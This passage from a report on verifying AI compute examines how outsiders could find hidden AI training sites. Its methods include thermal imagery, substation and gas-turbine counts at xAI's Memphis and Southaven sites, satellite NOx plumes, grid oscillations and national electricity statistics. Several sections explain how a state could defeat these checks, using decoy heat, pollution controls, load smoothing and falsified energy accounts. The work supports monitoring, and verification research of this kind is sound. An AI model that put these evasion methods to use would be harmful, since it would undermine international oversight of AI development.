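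The most useful satellite comparison would be between two images of the same finished building, one taken before it started running and one after. The roof and pavement would be the same in both, so construction would be unlikely to explain a lasting change in the cooling equipment's temperature relative to nearby roofs. Landsat and ECOSTRESS archives already contain such pairs for many large sites with known opening dates. A good test would give these pairs to analysts who don't know the dates, mixed with images of buildings that stayed empty.

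### Running or idle, but not how much power

A detailed thermal image from a cold, clear night should show whether a large air-cooled site is running at a substantial load. If the cooling units are much warmer than nearby roofs, something inside is producing heat. If every unit is cold on several such nights, the building is probably idle, unless it gets rid of its heat some other way. The image can also show which halls are running if each has its own cooling equipment. Where one plant cools several halls, it may show only that at least one of them is in use.

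An owner could fake activity more easily than hide it. Keeping 3,000 square meters of chiller surfaces 10°C warmer than the air would take roughly half a megawatt, at the rate of heat loss in Masley's calculation. A state could use a site heated this way as a decoy, to draw attention away from the real one or to make an enemy waste an attack. Warm transformers and a heavily loaded power line would be harder to fake.

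An analyst can use heat to rule out some industries, because furnaces and kilns have parts hundreds of degrees hotter than a chiller, but can't use it to distinguish AI chips from bitcoin miners.

An infrared image also can't give an exact figure for power. The heat a chiller removes depends on how much the air warms up and how much air the fans move. The image gives some indication of the warming but none of the airflow. If the airflow halves and the warming stays the same, the chiller removes half as much heat, but the metal around the fans could be about the same temperature. Counting warm chillers doesn't solve this, because an operator can run all of them at half speed. An analyst who has estimated a site's cooling capacity at 200 MW could use an infrared image to show that the site is running, but would need evidence from the power supply to tell whether it is drawing 80 MW or 160 MW.

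## Tracing the power supply: grid connections, on-site generation and load patterns

The equipment that supplies a site with power limits how much the site can draw. Analysts can often see this equipment in overhead images and sometimes find it in public records, but neither source usually shows how much power the site is using. An owner can also burn gas to generate power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. xAI did this in Memphis and then in Southaven, Mississippi, where outsiders have counted its turbines, taken thermal images of them and measured their exhaust from space.

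### How big a connection to look for

Large sites take power from three-phase lines, which carry:

power = 1.73 × voltage × current × power factor

The power factor, about 0.95 at a large site, accounts for current that delivers no useful power. Current heats the wires, so engineers supply larger loads at higher voltages to keep the current down. The figures below are rough engineering norms, and practice varies by country.

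| Facility power | Usual voltage | Example current | Lines | Open-air substation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10–35 kV | 300 amperes at 20 kV | 1 or 2, often buried | Under 0.3 hectares |
| 100 MW | 110–230 kV | 440 amperes at 138 kV | 2 | 1–2 hectares |
| 1,000 MW | 220–500 kV | 1,760 amperes at 345 kV | 2–4 or more | 5–20 hectares |

A 10 MW connection looks much like the one for a hospital or a shopping center, so it does little to help a searcher identify a data center. A 1,000 MW connection needs tall towers in a cleared strip around 50 meters wide, possibly for many kilometers. An owner can bury high-voltage cable over short distances, at several times the cost of overhead lines, but the trench is visible while it is open. Gas-insulated equipment can go indoors and takes up perhaps a fifth or less of the space of an open-air yard.

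Big AI sites can draw hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts from a single substation, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). A searcher can therefore look for a substation where large power lines arrive but few leave to serve towns or factories.

### Estimating the maximum power

Suppose an image shows two 138 kV lines entering a substation with three large transformers. The analyst can judge the voltage from the height of the towers and the spacing of the wires, or look it up on a grid map. Comparing the transformers with units of known rating suggests about 100 megavolt-amperes each, or 95 MW of useful power. Builders usually want a site to keep running if one transformer fails, so the analyst counts only two and estimates a capacity of 190 MW. Either line could deliver 227 MW at 1,000 amperes, so the transformers set the limit.

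The estimated 190 MW is about what 100,000 H100s need, but that figure could be badly wrong. A transformer's rating depends on its cooling as well as its size, so each one might be rated from 75 to 125 megavolt-amperes. The owner of a training site might also use all three transformers without a spare, so the true maximum could be from about 140 to 360 MW.

The Federation of American Scientists came much closer in the Colossus 1 case described earlier, because its analyst could compare the substation with a similar one nearby. That second substation was built for 150 MW but was supplying 142 MW.

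A second check compares the whole site's power supply with its estimated need. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* adds 300 MW from the grid to 198 MW from 12 remaining gas turbines, for a total of about 500 MW. Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power implies 408 to 476 MW of facility power, so the supply exceeds the estimated need by 5% to 22%. Cleanview also counted 119 large Tesla batteries, which could deliver about 120 MW, but the total excludes them because they only store power from other sources.

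The grid connection at Colossus 1 was only 8 MW until the first large substation began delivering power around May 2025. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) confirms that gas turbines had powered the first phase until then. An estimate made before that date from the working grid connection alone would have missed nearly all of the site's power use.

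Even a perfect estimate of a substation's capacity gives only an upper limit on a data center's power use, because owners build substations with room for later expansion. The transformers may indicate actual use better than the chillers do, because most of a transformer's waste heat rises with the square of the current. A typical large transformer would produce two to three times as much heat at 80% of its rated load as at 40%. A detailed thermal image might therefore help distinguish a site drawing 80 MW from one drawing 160 MW, but analysts would first need to calibrate the method on transformers with known loads, and allow for wind and cooling fans.

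### The paper trail of a connection

In the United States, a large customer asks a utility for power, the utility studies whether its lines can carry the load, and the request waits in a queue for any upgrades. Queues for new power plants are largely public, but queues for new loads more often appear as totals without customers' names. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) cites a queue of 108 GW of large loads, but developers often file several requests for one project, so much of the load in any such queue will never be built. Documents about individual projects can be more useful. For example, the Memphis utility published how many megawatts xAI had requested and received. State regulators also hold proceedings on new lines and special electricity contracts, though companies often get the details redacted.

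Gas generation can also be traced through pipeline records. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses federal filings to show that the contracted pipeline capacity for the Southaven site rose on May 7, 2026, in the month its turbines reached about 1.5 GW. The paper also uses scheduled gas deliveries, which indicate actual use more closely than an image of a substation can.

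European records are scattered among national grid operators and local distributors. European Union law requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use to a common database, but only combined figures are public. The law exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection, and a government would probably put a secret project in one of these. EU law also requires an environmental assessment, with public consultation, for long overhead power lines at 220 kV and above.

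In China, customers apply to a state-owned grid company for a connection, and there is no public queue to search. Environmental notices for new power lines and substations do appear online, as do many equipment tenders, and these can give a substation's location and capacity. Authorities can omit secret projects from these records, but an analyst might still look for large lines and substations that appear in satellite images without a matching notice.

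### Counting the turbines at Memphis and Southaven

Cleanview says mobile gas generators let xAI start its first data center in four months, when a grid connection in some American markets took more than five years. Local officials said that only 15 of the 35 turbines at Colossus 1 were operating in spring 2025. Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* describes how the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group opposed to the project, sent a photographer up in an airplane with a handheld thermal camera. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat.

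SemiAnalysis pointed out that an overhead picture of the Colossus 2 data center showed neither a substation nor turbines. The turbines were about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Southaven, on the site of a former power plant. Power lines connected them to the data center. An analyst looking only at the land around the building would have found no power supply large enough to run it.

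Several groups counted the Southaven turbines at different times. A lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, later made many of xAI's records public, which provide an unusually good check on those counts. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, compiled the dated counts in a letter to Elon Musk. The lawsuit is continuing after the court refused to dismiss it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

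| Date | Turbines on record | Outsiders' count |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | |
| January 2026 | 27 | 27, of which 15 running (Floodlight) |
| April 2026 | 46 (state regulator) | 33 (plaintiffs) |
| May 2026 | 57 | 59 (Cleanview) |
| June 2026 | 60 | |

Cleanview's count came from satellite images taken in mid-May and was within two turbines of the company's figure. A month earlier, the plaintiffs had missed more than a quarter of the turbines, possibly because xAI was adding them so quickly.

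Estimating the turbines' capacity is less reliable than counting them. Cleanview estimated 1.3 GW for the 59 turbines it counted, while the company's figures gave 1,445 MW for 60. Known models at the site include a 16.5 MW and a 35 MW turbine, so an analyst who assumed all 60 were the same model could estimate 990 MW or 2,100 MW.

The January count of 15 running turbines comes from a thermal drone flight described in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. According to Earthjustice, one of the groups behind the lawsuit, all 27 turbines together could produce 495 MW. If the 15 hot turbines were of average size, the site was producing at most about 275 MW during the flight. Public records showed that 18 of the 27 had run at some point since November, which fits the drone images.

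### What satellites can detect in the exhaust

A simple-cycle gas turbine turns a little over a third of its fuel's energy into electricity. Most of the rest leaves through the stack as exhaust at around 500°C, so a running turbine is much easier to detect in thermal images than a chiller. An airplane and a drone took the thermal images of Memphis and Southaven, but a satellite with pixels of a few meters should also be able to detect hot stacks.

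Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure because it absorbs certain colors of sunlight. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that covers the contiguous United States every daylight hour with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometers. They rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. They then corrected the results using seven power plants with known emissions, which the method had underestimated by a factor of 1.78.

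The plume first became detectable in December 2025, about four months after the first turbines arrived. Emissions were then 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, and they averaged 870 after February.

Qiang and colleagues went further by searching the contiguous United States without specifying a location in advance. They compared TEMPO data for 2026 with the two previous years and looked for local increases that lasted several months. Southaven ranked first or second in all 52 versions of the analysis that produced a ranking. Whenever it ranked second, the site of a Colorado wildfire ranked first. Southaven also ranked first in a separate comparison of 656 urban locations using the European instrument TROPOMI. TROPOMI covers the whole world, so the method isn't limited to North America.

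This is the strongest public evidence that a satellite search can find an AI site's power supply without a tip. But the researchers already knew about Southaven when they designed the search, and detecting one very large site doesn't show how often the search would miss others. The search also detects any new source of pollution, so it could just as easily flag an ordinary power plant.

The amount of pollution is a poor measure of power output. Qiang and colleagues used turbine specifications and operating records to estimate that the fleet emitted 216 kilograms an hour from April to July, about a quarter of the 870 kilograms an hour that Gauld and colleagues give for a slightly longer period. The higher figure could be right only if the turbines were much dirtier than their specifications suggest. At the 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour that Qiang and colleagues give for turbines without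 catalytic controls, it would require about 1,900 MW, more than the entire fleet could produce. The lower figure implies an average output of about 590 MW, which is more plausible, but it relies on typical emission rates rather than measurements from each turbine's stack.

This kind of search would probably miss smaller or cleaner sites. Qiang and colleagues found only a small increase while the fleet's capacity was below 700 MW. At their emission rate, 200 MW of uncontrolled turbines would emit about 92 kilograms an hour, roughly a sixth of the amount in the first detection. A state could also hide a site from these satellites by fitting ordinary pollution controls. Catalytic controls cut emissions to about 0.04 kilograms per megawatt-hour, so even 1,000 MW would emit only about 40 kilograms an hour. Gauld and colleagues calculate that their method could not detect the permanent plant planned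 for Southaven, whose 41 controlled turbines would emit about 47 kilograms an hour.

The evidence from Colossus 1 is less clear because it had fewer turbines. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis had risen by only 3%, but peak levels immediately around the data center had risen by 79%.

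### Steady over the day, unsteady within the second

Homes and offices use less power at night, but a training run continues around the clock for weeks, so its average load stays fairly flat, like an aluminum smelter's. The load of a data center that answers users' questions follows their daily habits more closely. Cooling adds a seasonal change. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center where summer cooling sometimes took more power than the designers had planned for.

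The load is much less steady from one moment to the next. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power can fall by 80% almost instantly. If 100,000 H100s did this together, the load from the chips alone would drop by 56 MW and then rise again.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports power measurements from a large training job. Most of the variation in power occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second. This is a problem for the grid because parts of it have natural frequencies. Power flows on long transmission lines between regions can oscillate at less than 1 cycle a second, generators near each other at about 1 to 2.5, and the shafts of large turbines at 7 or more. A load that keeps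 varying at one of these frequencies can build up an oscillation, much as small, well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing.

The paper compares three ways to smooth the load:

- Software can give the chips extra calculations whenever they would otherwise go idle. The team's version, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5%.
- Nvidia's GB200 chips can keep their power above a set floor. With the floor at 90% of rated power, a simulation used 10.5% more energy.
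- Batteries or capacitors in the racks can charge during the pauses and discharge during the calculations, which wastes little energy but requires more equipment.

Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with one of the other methods. They tested parts of this on hardware and parts in simulation, so the paper does not show the full combination working at a large site. Meta has since demonstrated software smoothing on a cluster of 83,000 GB200 chips. Ardestani and colleagues ran small dummy calculations continuously on the cluster, and report that this removed the training pulses from the site's load while slowing the work by less than 3%.

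In July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line led data centers in one area to switch to their backup supplies, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand almost at once, according to a NERC review. A grid operator could use such events to identify loads that behave like data centers. An outsider would notice a change in the grid's frequency but would not know from that alone which buildings had caused it.

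### Measuring the swings from a distance

All the generators on a connected grid turn together, so a disturbance in one place slightly changes the frequency everywhere. Anyone with a good sensor and an electrical socket can measure it, and an embassy has plenty of sockets. Leaving out resonance and local effects, the size of the change is roughly:

frequency change = grid frequency × power swing ÷ (12.6 × H × generating capacity × swings per second)

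H is how long, in seconds, the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output, and is typically about 4. A load that rises and falls by 100 MW around its average once a second would move the frequency of a 50 Hz grid with 500 GW of generators running by only about 0.0002 Hz. On an isolated grid of 10 GW, the change would be 0.01 Hz.

Sensors that plug into ordinary sockets can measure frequency to about 0.0005 Hz, so no single reading would show the smaller signal. Averaging over many hours might recover it if the training rhythm stayed constant. But the rhythm changes when developers change the model or the number of chips, and other equipment also produces oscillations.

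Power disturbances can travel far through a grid. Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida caused power swings of about 200 MW. The oscillation was close to one of the grid's natural frequencies, and recorders across the eastern United States picked it up. It stopped only when the unit shut down. However, the source was a power plant rather than a data center, and the operators had a network of instruments and knew everything that was connected.

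There is less evidence for data centers. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) says that grid monitoring reports have linked them to oscillations near one cycle a second. The study uses a model because measurements from the newest data centers were not public. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also relies on simulated grids. Finding an unknown training site from its effect on the power at a distant socket remains untested.

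The swings would be easier to measure close to the site. NVIDIA says other grid customers can experience them as spikes or sags in voltage, so a sensor on the same local network might record them. According to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), running finished models does not produce the same patterns, so a regular pulse of tens of megawatts would point to training, which the searcher could not learn from heat.

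Someone near the power line could also measure its magnetic field, which depends on the current and therefore on actual use. A 138 kV line carrying 100 MW, with its wires 5 meters apart, produces an alternating field of about 70 nanoteslas at 100 meters, which ordinary instruments can measure. The field falls with the square of the distance, so it is 10,000 times weaker at 10 kilometers, and a satellite could not measure it. Burying the cables or pairing circuits also weakens the field.

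An owner can defeat most attempts to detect the pulses in a site's power use by smoothing them, and has good reason to do so even with nothing to hide, since the swings can damage equipment. Smoothing with dummy calculations raises the low points without lowering the high ones, so the site uses more electricity in total, which someone comparing national supply with known demand might notice. A site running entirely on its own generators would not disturb the public grid at all.

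## Looking for unexplained demand in national energy statistics

An owner who smooths a site's power use still needs at least as much electricity over the year. If the site is on the public grid, that electricity should appear in the country's energy accounts. An analyst can add up the country's electricity supply, subtract every use with a known explanation, and see what remains. This method doesn't require an address or an image, but it works only if the site's electricity use is larger than the error in the accounts. In a country the size of China, that error is much larger than any data center's electricity use.

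### Subtracting the known uses

The calculation is:

residual demand = generation + imports − exports − losses − known uses

The table works it through for an imaginary country. The last column gives a plausible standard error for each figure.

| Item | TWh a year | Error (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation plus imports, minus exports | 100 | 0.5 |
| Losses on the grid | 6 | 0.6 |
| Power plants' own use | 4 | 0.4 |
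| Industry | 38 | 0.8 |
| Households | 28 | 0.6 |
| Services, transport and farming | 20 | 1.0 |
| Residual demand | 4 | 1.7 |

If the errors are independent, the error in the residual is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.7 TWh. By chance alone, slightly under 1% of honest countries would have a residual of 4 TWh or more. The 4 TWh here is therefore worth investigating, but checking 100 honest countries would turn up, on average, about one residual this large.

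In general, the target's annual consumption must exceed the error in the residual, preferably by a factor of two or more. In this country, that means about 3.3 TWh, the amount a site with 470 MW of facility power would use in a year at a load factor of 80%.

Errors that stay the same from year to year cancel out when the analyst looks at the change in the residual, so a jump from 4 TWh to 11 TWh would be much more informative than a steady 11 TWh. The analyst would still have to allow for hot summers, new electric cars and anything else that changed.

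Before counting metered electricity as a "known" use, the analyst also has to be able to explain what it was used for, because a secret data center might have an ordinary meter and pay its bills as a steelworks. Subtracting the official total for the steel industry would then remove the data center's use too, leaving a residual of zero. To avoid this, the analyst has to estimate the industry's use from something else, such as the amount of steel it produced, which adds another error.

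### The statistical difference

Official energy balances include a statistical difference for electricity, which *Methodology notes for the energy balance*, from the UK energy department (DESNZ), defines as supply minus demand. The notes cite international guidance that statisticians should try to keep this difference below 1% for electricity. A difference of zero is a bad sign, because it suggests that somebody adjusted the figures to match.

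The difference has many innocent causes. The UN Statistics Division, which sets the international standard for these balances, mentions sampling errors and sources that cover different periods or areas. A large difference means that some of the data are wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't show which.

A hidden site might not affect this line. Under the UN standard, stolen electricity counts as a loss, so a site that took power before it reached a meter would raise losses instead. Military use goes under "not elsewhere specified", where a government could put a secret project without breaking any statistical rule. Some countries also combine statistical differences with losses. Albania's official account, INSTAT's *Balance of Electric Power 2025*, adds them to non-technical losses, which are mostly theft and unbilled use, so an outsider can't tell measurement error from theft.

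### One gigawatt in a large country and a small one

A site with 1 GW of facility power and a load factor of 80% uses 7.0 TWh a year. The table compares this with four countries' annual consumption and with a 1% error in those figures, which is the limit in the international guidance. The figure for Kazakhstan is from 2021 and the others are from 2025.

| Country | Consumption | Share used by a 1 GW site | Site that would use 1% |
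|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,368 TWh | 0.07% | 14,800 MW |
| Kazakhstan | 114 TWh | 6% | 160 MW |
| Ireland | 33 TWh | 21% | 47 MW |
| Luxembourg | 6.5 TWh | 107% | 9 MW |

Luxembourg used 6,529 GWh in 2025, according to Chronicle.lu (2026), so a 1 GW site would more than double its consumption. Consumption grew by 189 GWh that year, equivalent to a steady load of 22 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s would account for most of that growth.

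China's total comes from *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026) in China Information News, the national statistics bureau's newspaper. Consumption grew by 5% in 2025, or about 490 TWh, enough to supply 70 sites of 1 GW. Looking at changes rather than totals doesn't help much either, because so much other electricity use is changing too. Enerdata's *China's electricity demand rose by 5% in 2025* reports that power use rose by 30% in the digital economy and new technologies, and by 50% in battery charging and swapping.

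The published Chinese figures aren't detailed enough to calculate a useful residual. The four sectors in the release add up exactly to the total, so there is no statistical difference to examine. The National Bureau of Statistics of China puts generation at 9,716 TWh, which is 652 TWh less than consumption, mainly because the generation figure covers only larger industrial firms and omits many small producers, such as households with solar panels. Hidden computing would have the opposite effect, leaving supply above recorded use. To find one 1 GW site by subtracting consumption from generation, an analyst would have to estimate the missing generation to within about 1%.

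The method can therefore rule out a large hidden site on Luxembourg's grid, but it has almost no chance of finding one in China from national totals, because a site with 100,000 H100s would use about 0.01% of China's electricity.

### Regional, monthly and hourly figures

A data center uses a larger share of a region's electricity than of the whole country's. A 1 GW site would use less than 0.2% of American electricity but about an eighth of Oregon's. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026) reports that data centers use about 23% of the state's electricity after a decade of growth, and that they account for 96% of the growth in its power sales since 2020. A change that large would be hard to miss in a single state's statistics. In China, a 1 GW site would use around 14% of the electricity of the island province of Hainan, which consumes about 50 TWh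 a year. But the analyst also needs to know how much power flows between regions, which grid companies don't always publish.

Hourly data help because a training site runs through the night. Suppose demand in a region varies from 10 GW before dawn to 18 GW in the evening. A new site drawing a steady 800 MW would add 8% to the minimum but only 4% to the maximum. Comparing nights with similar temperatures before and after the change removes much of the effect of weather. Aluminum smelters also run all night, and many people charge their cars then, so a higher minimum is evidence of new nighttime load but doesn't identify it as a data center.

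Monthly data can show when the load began. If a region's demand rose in the same month that satellite images first showed a building's fans running, the two observations would support each other. The rise would also give a rough figure for the site's actual power use, which images can't provide.

Countries differ a lot in what they publish.

| Place | Most detailed regular public data on demand | Data centers shown separately |
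|---|---|---|
| United States | Hourly, by grid area | No, but a survey is planned |
| Most of the European Union | Hourly or every 15 minutes, by country or market zone | In a few countries, including Ireland |
| Great Britain | Half-hourly | Separate official estimates |
| China | Monthly, by broad sector | Only growth rates for related industries |
| Many poorer countries | Yearly, often late | Rarely |

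Outsiders often rely on the International Energy Agency (IEA) for data on countries that publish little themselves. The April 2026 edition of the IEA's *Electricity information* has simplified 2024 figures for 152 countries, including some of the agency's own estimates. The detailed figures for countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, stop at 2023. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is newer than that, so these detailed figures are too old to reveal most of the sites a searcher would care about.

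### How much electricity known data centers use

An analyst has to subtract the electricity that declared data centers use before looking for an undeclared one. Few countries measure this use, but Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) does, and its method is also a good model for a search.

Irish electricity meter records don't show which customers are data centers. *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, describes how statisticians searched about 2.6 million meters to find them. They looked for the names and aliases of known operators, examined customers in certain business parks, and checked every meter that recorded more than 1 GWh a year. They then picked out meters whose high use they could not explain by a large workforce or another activity, such as making cement. The largest users have meters that record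 every 15 minutes.

A steady load of 114 kW uses 1 GWh in a year. A 2 MW site, about the size needed to break the strictest proposed training ban within a month, would use around 14 GWh, so it would be examined. The method is much more sensitive than a national residual because it looks at each customer separately. It could still miss a data center behind a factory's meter, and it would miss one that generated all its own power. The CSO also warns that new data centers may use too little at first to reach its thresholds. The search needs the grid company's cooperation, which a foreign intelligence service would not have.

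Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centers used 7,663 GWh in 2025, or 23% of the country's metered electricity, up from 1,240 GWh, or 5%, in 2015. All other customers' use rose by 8% over the decade. If nobody had known about the data centers, more than three-quarters of the growth in demand would have been unexplained.

The quarterly figures show how steady these loads are. The CSO notes a slowdown in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, but the first quarter has fewer hours than the fourth. Average power rose from 829 MW in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 843 MW in the first quarter of 2025. An analyst who compared only the quarterly totals might mistake the shorter quarter for a seasonal dip in demand.

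The United States has many electricity statistics but no complete measurement of data centers' electricity use. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, runs ten electric power surveys, including annual, monthly and daily ones (EIA, 2025). They collect data from the companies that produce and sell electricity, which don't necessarily report what each customer does with it. The EIA therefore began voluntary pilot surveys in March, after identifying 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). A letter from the EIA's administrator describes the pilots as a step toward a mandatory national survey. The pilots include questions about electricity generated on site, which may never appear in a utility's sales.

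On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed a national survey of data centers. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, starting in 2027, with an estimated 1,400 responses a year. The notice doesn't state whether answering would be compulsory, and the agency would publish only combined figures. The survey can't find a site that is missing from its mailing list, but it would reduce the error in estimates of how much electricity known data centers use.

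Until then, the main American figures come from models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) multiplies expected shipments of equipment by the electricity each device uses and adds cooling. It projects that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. The lowest and highest scenarios differ by about 320 TWh, which is what 45 sites of 1 GW would use. Much of that difference is uncertainty about the future, but a model based on shipments would also leave out equipment shipped without a record.

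British statistics include data centers under "Post and Telecommunications", according to DESNZ's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 5* (2026), but the department has also published a separate estimate for data centers for 2020 to 2024. In countries that publish only the broader category, the total could include a hidden data center's electricity use without looking unusual.

### Kazakhstan's surge in 2021

Officials have twice had a chance to trace unexplained electricity demand to computers mining cryptocurrency. In 2021, Kazakhstan's energy ministry noticed that electricity use had risen by about 8% since the start of the year, compared with normal growth of 1% or 2%. The extra 6 or 7 percentage points come to roughly 7 TWh a year, about what a 1 GW data center would use. Growth over the full year turned out to be about 6%, so the unexplained part was closer to 5 TWh, and some of that was probably due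 to the economy recovering from the pandemic.

Officials already had good reason to suspect cryptocurrency miners, who were moving their machines across the border after China banned mining that spring. The ministry estimated that registered miners were drawing about 600 MW and unregistered ones up to 1,200 MW. Together they would have used almost 16 TWh in a full year, more than the unexplained growth, but some had been there before 2021 and others arrived partway through the year.

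Data from bitcoin mining pools and the bitcoin network gave better evidence than the electricity accounts. Miners usually join pools, which can see their members' internet addresses. Using data from several pools, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that Kazakhstan's share of the world's bitcoin computing rose from about 8% in April 2021 to 18% in August. When the government shut down the internet during protests in January 2022, the whole bitcoin network's computing power fell by around 12%. That is hard to explain unless a lot of mining was taking place in Kazakhstan.

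Inspectors then found some of the machines. In February 2022 the ministry reported disconnecting 13 mining sites with a combined 202 MW, and the following month the authorities announced the closure of another 106 operations. The 202 MW is a sixth of the upper estimate for unregistered mining, so the total remained an estimate even after the cause of the extra demand was clear.

Most of this electricity probably went through a meter, so the official balance could have added up throughout. Officials noticed that total demand was higher than they had forecast. Comparing demand with a forecast may therefore be a better way to find a hidden site than looking at the statistical difference.

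### Iran's illegal miners

In June 2019, Iran's energy ministry reported an unusual 7% rise in the past month's electricity use and blamed cryptocurrency miners using heavily subsidized power. Officials said they had found about 1,000 machines in two abandoned factories, but these drew only around 1 MW, while a 7% rise in Iran would have been more than 2,000 MW. The discovery showed that illegal mining existed, but not that it had caused the rise. Iranians also turn on their air conditioners in June, which could have increased demand.

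The estimates grew after blackouts in 2021. In January the state power company said it had closed 1,620 illegal cryptocurrency mining sites that together used 250 MW. By May officials estimated that unlicensed mining used about 2,000 MW and licensed mining 300 MW, and the government banned all mining for the summer. A drought had also reduced Iran's hydropower. Officials had a reason to exaggerate the miners' role in the blackouts, since the alternative was to blame the grid they managed.

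The clearest observation came by accident in June 2025, when Iran's government cut off most internet access during the war with Israel. The head of Tehran's electricity distribution company later said that demand had dropped by 2,400 MW because more than 900,000 illegal mining machines had gone offline. That is about 2.7 kW each, which is realistic for a mining machine. But he may have calculated the number of machines from the drop, and many offices and factories had closed during the fighting, which would also have reduced demand. Later that summer, the reported number of active machines was only 427,000.

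In both countries, the government was doing the searching. It could read the meters, send inspectors and offer rewards to informants, but it still didn't know the size of the problem to within a factor of two. A foreign analyst looking for a site that the government was hiding would have none of those advantages. An internet shutdown wouldn't reveal a secret training site either, because the site could keep running on its own internal network.

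### What a state would have to falsify

Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent for checking official claims against energy data. Economists compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suspected that China had exaggerated the growth. That check relies on accurate energy figures. A state hiding a data center would have a reason to falsify them, and it would then have to make the accounts balance.

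The state has two basic choices. One is to remove the site's electricity from both the generation and consumption figures. For a 1 GW site, spreading the missing 7 TWh over 100 large coal plants would lower the reported output of each by less than 2%. The plants would then appear to burn slightly too much coal for their output, so the state would also have to remove about 3 million tonnes of coal from the statistics or accept that the plants looked a little less efficient. Three million tonnes is about 0.06% of the 4.83 billion tonnes China mined in 2025.

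The state's other choice is to leave the generation figure unchanged and add the 7 TWh to another use. It could report higher grid losses, which in China might mean raising the loss rate from 4.5% to just under 4.6%. In Ireland, adding 7 TWh would raise the rate by about 21 percentage points. If the state assigned the electricity to aluminum production instead, it would also have to invent roughly half a million tonnes of metal, or somebody could notice that the smelters appeared less efficient.

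Wasil and colleagues also suggest that an evader could put the data center inside a power plant. The data center's electricity could then pass as the plant's own use, which for a coal plant is typically 5% to 8% of output. A 4 GW coal plant with an average output of 2,400 MW might use 140 MW itself. Doubling that figure would hide a 140 MW data center, but hiding one that averages 800 MW would raise the plant's apparent own use to nearly 40% of its output.

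Imports and exports are harder to falsify because the neighboring country records the same flows. Detailed statistics are also harder to falsify, since provincial and monthly figures have to add up to the altered annual total and hourly figures have to look realistic. The simplest way for a government to avoid this work is to stop publishing detailed statistics. Suddenly withdrawing the figures for one province would draw attention to that province, but a government that had never published them would reveal nothing by continuing to withhold them.

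Honest errors in national energy statistics can be larger than any falsification a state would need to hide a data center. In 2015 China raised its figure for coal use in 2012 by about 600 million tonnes, or 17%, after an economic census found consumption that earlier surveys had missed. That much coal could power about 200 sites of 1 GW. A state that wanted to hide a site could therefore blame any discrepancy on poor statistics.

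An intelligence service might get better data by stealing it. Wasil and colleagues include stolen grid data in their description of energy monitoring, though they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. With stolen meter readings, an analyst could search customer by customer, as the Irish statisticians did. If the readings for one substation or factory differed from the published figures, the analyst would also know where to look next.

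## Checking official figures with night-time lights and other satellite measurements

A government can falsify or withhold its energy statistics, but it can't easily stop satellites from recording its cities and power plants. Night-time light gives a rough estimate of ordinary electricity demand, and the vapor, heat and gases from power plants give a rough estimate of generation. If generation is much larger than ordinary demand, something that emits little light may be using the difference. In most countries both estimates are too imprecise to reveal a 1 GW data center, though the comparison can work in a small or isolated area.

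### How satellites measure light

The longest record comes from DMSP, a series of American military weather satellites whose sensors were built to detect moonlit clouds. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) describes how government scientists turn the images into yearly maps by discarding cloudy nights, bright moonlight and forest fires. The maps begin in 1992 and give each pixel, a little under a kilometer wide at the equator, a brightness from 0 to 63. A pixel at 63 is saturated, so any further increase in brightness doesn't register. Light from a town also spreads into neighboring pixels (blooming), which makes the town look larger than it is. The data don't record changes in the sensor's sensitivity, so some of the difference between two years may come from the instrument.

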